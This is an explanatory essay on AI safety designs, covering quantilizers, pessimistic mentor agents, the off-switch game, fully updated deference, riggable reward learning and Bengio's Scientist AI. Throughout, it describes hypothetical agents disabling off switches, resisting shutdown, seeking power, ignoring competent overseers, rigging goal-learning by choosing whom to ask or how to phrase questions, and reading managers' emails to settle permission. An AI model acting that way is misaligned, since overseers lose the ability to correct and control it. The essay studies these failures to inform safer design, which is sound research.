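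A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted way of behaving, such as what the company's clerks would do. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top actions that make up a fraction *q* of the base probability, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its base probability. If several actions tie at the cut-off, the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them, also in proportion to their base probabilities.

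Suppose that one clerk in 1,000 would use the password to get the last 300 addresses, causing $1,500 of harm, and that nothing else the clerks do would harm anyone.

1. On average, a clerk does 0.001 × 1,500 = $1.50 of harm.
2. With partial credit, an agent that maximises its gain always uses the password, because this has the highest value on its own accounting. It does $1,500 of harm.
3. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 keeps the best tenth of the clerks' behaviour, which includes the password. Each action it keeps becomes ten times as likely as before, so it uses the password one time in 100 and does $15 of harm on average.

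In general, no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times the base level, provided harm is never negative. This holds even if nobody has told the agent what counts as harm.

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If one clerk in ten would use the password, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would use it every time. Risk also accumulates across decisions. An agent with a 1% chance of using a password in each of 100 independent decisions has a 63% chance of using one at least once. Raising *q* makes the agent safer but brings its results closer to those of an ordinary clerk.

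Quantilizers can also seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the argument that most goals favour keeping options open to quantilizers, among other decision rules. Its quantilizer draws from a uniform base distribution, which gives every available outcome the same probability. A distribution based on how careful people behave could give dangerous outcomes much less probability, but someone would have to estimate it, and it may be of little use for tasks that no person has done.

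### An agent that assumes the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that relies on a mentor, either a person or a program known to be safe. The agent considers many models of how the world works and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Before acting, it takes the most probable models, one by one, until their combined probability exceeds a level *β*. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value across those models.

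Suppose the supplier agent considers three models and values outcomes on a scale where 0 means it will never earn any reward again.

| What the agent thinks may be true | Probability | Value of opening the files | Value of writing letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will mind | 60% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A few suppliers will complain | 37% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| The company will shut the agent down for good | 3% | 0 | 0.6 |

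An agent that maximised expected value would open the files, because doing so is worth about 0.84 on average. A pessimistic agent with *β* = 0.95 would also open them, because the first two models have a combined probability of 97%, so it ignores the third. With *β* = 0.98 it includes all three, so the worst case for opening the files is 0 and it writes letters instead.

One dangerous option therefore doesn't make the agent defer, because it can choose a safer one. It defers to the mentor when every policy has a worst-case value of zero, or when the mentor seems likely to do better. To judge the second condition, the agent picks a world model and a mentor model at random, weighted by its beliefs, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve. It defers if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin.

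Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking falls towards zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. The probability that the agent ever causes such an event for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − *β*)/(*c* · *w*),

where *w* is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true model of the world. The other factor, *c*, compares this with the initial probability of a model that is identical until the event happens and then gives no reward ever again. The proof works because a sufficiently pessimistic agent always includes that second model, which makes causing the event worth nothing in the worst case.

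The proof assumes that the agent's models include both the true world and the mentor's real way of choosing. It also assumes that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum, and that a program with limited time and memory could determine from the agent's history whether its next action would bring about the event. The bound is useful only when *β* is very close to 1. If *w* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.1, *β* = 0.95 gives a limit of 50, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1. Reducing the limit to 1% would take *β* = 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest having the mentor act for a while first, so that the agent starts with a better idea of the true world. If this raised *w* to 0.9, *β* = 0.9991 would be enough.

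This result is unusual because it covers harms that nobody knows how to define. The mentor only has to avoid causing a disaster, and need not recognise one in the making. But the protection against an event ends the first time it happens. If the mentor opens a private file for good reason, the theorem no longer protects against the agent opening others. It also does not cover events that leave no trace in the agent's history, such as a double hold that the processor reports as two declined charges.

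Pessimism also discourages the exploration that would close gaps, and useful novelty along with harmful novelty. The agent is a mathematical ideal that is feasible to run only with very simple models, and the proof that it will match its mentor sets no limit on how long that will take.

### What it is worth to ask permission

The supplier agent may not know whether "complete the database" allows it to open private files. This is a knowledge gap, so the agent can calculate the value of asking.

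*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses an agent that wants to maximise a person's utility but doesn't know the utility *U* of a proposed action. The agent can act without consulting the person, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off, which has a utility of 0. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Suppose the person knows *U* and allows the action only if it is beneficial, and that *U* is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

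1. Acting immediately has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
2. If the agent waits, the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.
3. Waiting is therefore worth 4 more than the next best option.

When the probability *p* that the action is good is at least one half, acting yields 20*p* − 10 and waiting yields 10*p*, so the advantage of waiting is 10(1 − *p*).

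| Agent's probability that the action is good | Act | Wait | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.999 | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.01 |

For any beliefs about *U*, the advantage is the smaller of two quantities,

E[*U* | *U* > 0] · P(*U* > 0) and E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · P(*U* < 0).

The first is the gain over switching off and the second is the gain over acting immediately. Neither can be negative, and both are positive if the agent is unsure whether the action would turn out well or badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same reasoning shows free information never has a negative expected value. The gain depends on the agent treating the person's decision as evidence about *U*. If the agent regarded the off switch as a random event, it would gain nothing by leaving the switch working.

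Asking takes time and attention. If this lowers the payoff by 0.2, an agent with these payoffs asks only when its confidence is below 98%. It asks more readily when the stakes are higher. If the bad outcome were −100, an agent that was 99% confident would expect 8.9 from acting and 9.9 from waiting, and would again gain 1 by asking. But the agent has to know that the stakes are higher. If the supplier agent counts a breach of privacy as a minor nuisance, it has no reason to ask.

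An overconfident agent asks too rarely for the same reason that it skips useful checks. Suppose that asking reduces utility by 0.5 and the agent is 99% confident that its action is right, but the true probability is 60%. It estimates that asking would gain only 0.1 before subtracting that 0.5, so it acts without asking. Its true expected utility is then 2, compared with 5.5 if it had asked.

People also make mistakes. If the overseer gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, waiting is worth 10(*p* − *e*), which is more than acting is worth only when *e* is below 1 − *p*. An agent that is 60% confident would therefore consult someone who is wrong less than 40% of the time, but at 99% confidence it would require an error rate below 1%. Ignoring a person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not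 offer its passenger an off switch. But an agent that overestimates itself or underestimates its overseers will ignore competent adults too. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

Designers can't solve this by making the agent as unsure as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty gave the agent a stronger incentive to wait, but the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Excess uncertainty reduced that value more when the agent had more actions to choose from, because a very unsure agent is also bad at choosing which one to propose.

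### When the agent has nothing left to learn

An agent has an incentive to ask its overseers questions only while it expects to learn something. Stopping is harmless if the agent has learned what they want. The problem of fully updated deference arises when an agent has learned everything its assumptions allow and still has the wrong goal.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the problem as MIRI's objection to the approach of CHAI, the Berkeley research centre led by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*. In its example, people believe they have programmed an AI to optimise their preferences, but the AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is unsure about the colour, so it has a reason to learn more about it, but its uncertainty doesn't extend to whether people want the paperclips.

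The supplier agent could have a similar flaw. Suppose it assumes the company wants the addresses either as quickly or as cheaply as possible, and has no hypothesis in which the company cares about privacy. If an employee objects to it opening the files, it can interpret the objection only as evidence about speed or cost, or as a mistake. Once it is sure which of the two the company wants, it can't learn anything more from objections.

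*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. It presents scenarios in which errors in the agent's model of possible rewards remove its incentive to obey shutdown commands. Carey argues for considering systems whose obedience depends on fewer assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that engineers have verified. A simple example is a lock on the private files that only the legal department can open. The company would have to check the lock, but not the agent's beliefs about what people want.

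Deference also weakens when the agent can find the answer elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on the available information as well as on calibration. This matters especially for an agent that closes gaps, because it can treat whether it has permission as another gap to fill. It could settle the question by reading its managers' emails to find out what they would say, instead of waiting for them, but that would also extend its access.

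*Human Control* (2023) proves that, under four conditions, an agent of this type shuts down when it should. Two of them are that people never request an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows everything they have observed. Companies rarely meet the second of these. For example, the legal department may know of a complaint that has never reached the agent, and the agent would then misjudge the reasons for a refusal.

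*The Veto Variable* also describes an approach by Thornley that doesn't require uncertainty about goals. His proposed agents have no preference between shorter and longer runs, and so no reason to prevent or hasten a shutdown. Such an agent could still open private files while running, so this approach addresses only part of the problem. Immediate shutdown is also not always desirable. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the requirement relative to particular circumstances, because the right behaviour may differ between them. For example, engineers may want the payment agent to finish or undo a ledger move before it stops.

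### Influencing the answer

An agent that learns its goal from people may also be able to influence what they tell it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, described an agent that updates its values as choosing its own future values. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analysed the problem using the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The child adopts whatever goal the first parent it asks gives it, and a banker's rewards are easier to obtain than a doctor's.

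If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its goal by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. If the parents always agree, asking either one only reveals a fact that was already settled, and the process is uninfluenceable. In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, and they may disagree. The process is then unriggable because the child cannot make "banker" more likely on average, though its choice of parent can still change the answer.

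Armstrong and colleagues tested simple agents that learned by trial and error on a grid of 12 squares. Reaching a pile of money earned a reward of 10 under the banker's goal, reaching a stethoscope earned 1 under the doctor's goal, and each step subtracted 0.1. The researchers treated the mother's answer as the correct goal and compared ordinary agents with agents whose goal was fixed as whatever she would say.

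- When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent asked neither. Without an answer it gave each goal half weight, so it went straight to the money and earned 4.9 by its own accounting. Judged by the correct goal, it earned −0.1, while the other agent earned 0.9.
- When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the ordinary agent walked to the mother for an answer it could already predict, then went back for the money. It earned 9.5, compared with 9.9 for going directly.
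- When the two answers were independent and equally likely to be either, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected 5.2 but earned 2.45 on average by the correct goal, while the other agent earned 5.0.

A company has equivalents of all three. The supplier agent could ask a sales manager who wants the database finished, instead of asking the legal department. It could avoid asking anyone and treat the lack of an answer as partial permission, or it could ask whoever replies fastest. The off-switch game doesn't cover these cases because it has only one person, whose preferences the agent can't change.

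Armstrong and colleagues propose making the goal depend on something the agent can't affect. If an agent is told to follow the instructions that someone will put in an envelope in an hour, it can write those instructions itself. If it must instead follow the instructions that person would have written had the agent never been switched on, it gains nothing by forging them. The company could similarly tell its agent to follow the permissions that the legal department would have given if the agent had not existed.

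A serious drawback of this fix is that an uninfluenceable learning process requires people to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify the process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Overseers who rank gaps every week want to change their minds as they learn more, which gives the agent repeated opportunities to influence them through its descriptions of the gaps. A rule that only the legal department can give permission would stop the agent from choosing whom to ask, but the agent could still influence the answer by how it phrases the question.

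### A predictor that does not act

A more radical proposal is to build a system that identifies uncertainties but has no goal of resolving them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this system Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories that explain the available data and gives each a probability. Its inference machine then uses these theories to estimate the probability of any proposed answer to a question.

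Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals to be dangerous in the ways they fear. Scientist AI should be intelligent, but it could affect the world only by giving probabilities. Its training objective would have a single correct solution, which should leave it no freedom to choose answers for their effects.

For the retry question, such a system might find that two theories fit the evidence equally well: the processor discards every repeated request, or it discards only those with the same reference number. The system would then report a 50% chance of a double charge when a retry has a new number. Bengio and colleagues say that such predictions can also help design experiments, so the system could identify sending a duplicate request to the test system as the experiment most likely to settle the question. A person would decide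 whether to run it. The system is designed to report without having authority to act, so this approach doesn't rely on permissions to restrain an agent that has a goal.

The system that Bengio and colleagues propose would still have blind spots because it would prefer simpler theories, with a prior probability that falls exponentially with the length of the theory in bits. The payment agent's wrong rule, "multiply every price by 100", is shorter than the correct rule, which makes an exception for yen. If the exception takes ten more bits to state, the wrong rule starts out 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable, and the 1,000 records don't change that ratio because both rules fit them equally well. The system would then be about 99.9% confident in the wrong price. It would still keep the correct rule as a possibility, so a single yen record could reverse its conclusion.

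Bengio and colleagues accept that someone could turn the predictor into an agent. A user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to achieve some goal, have another program carry out each answer, and feed the results back in. A company might do this to save time reviewing proposed experiments. Bengio and colleagues would use a second copy of the system as a guardrail, which would withhold an answer or block an action whenever the estimated probability of harm exceeded a threshold. Small risks could still add up. With a threshold of 1%, an agent could take 1,000 actions that each had a 0.5% chance of causing harm, and on average five would cause harm. The guardrail would also have to be at least as capable as the system it guards.

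Predictions can influence events even if nobody turns the predictor into an agent. For example, an election forecast may change how people vote. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen in a world where the system did not exist or had no effect, much as Armstrong and colleagues' envelope holds what someone would have written without the agent. But the answer may not be what the user needs. An engineer who wants to know whether a payment will fail after she acts on the system's warning needs a prediction that accounts for the warning.

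The promised accuracy is a limit that the system approaches with more computing power, so any real version would be an approximation. The choice of language for the theories is also unsettled, even though it determines which theories count as simple.

Competition may be a greater obstacle than any of these. Bengio and colleagues describe commercial and military pressure to build more autonomous systems, and a company whose agent closes gaps immediately may outpace one whose staff review every experiment. They conclude that technical safeguards will not be enough without laws, incentives and international agreements.
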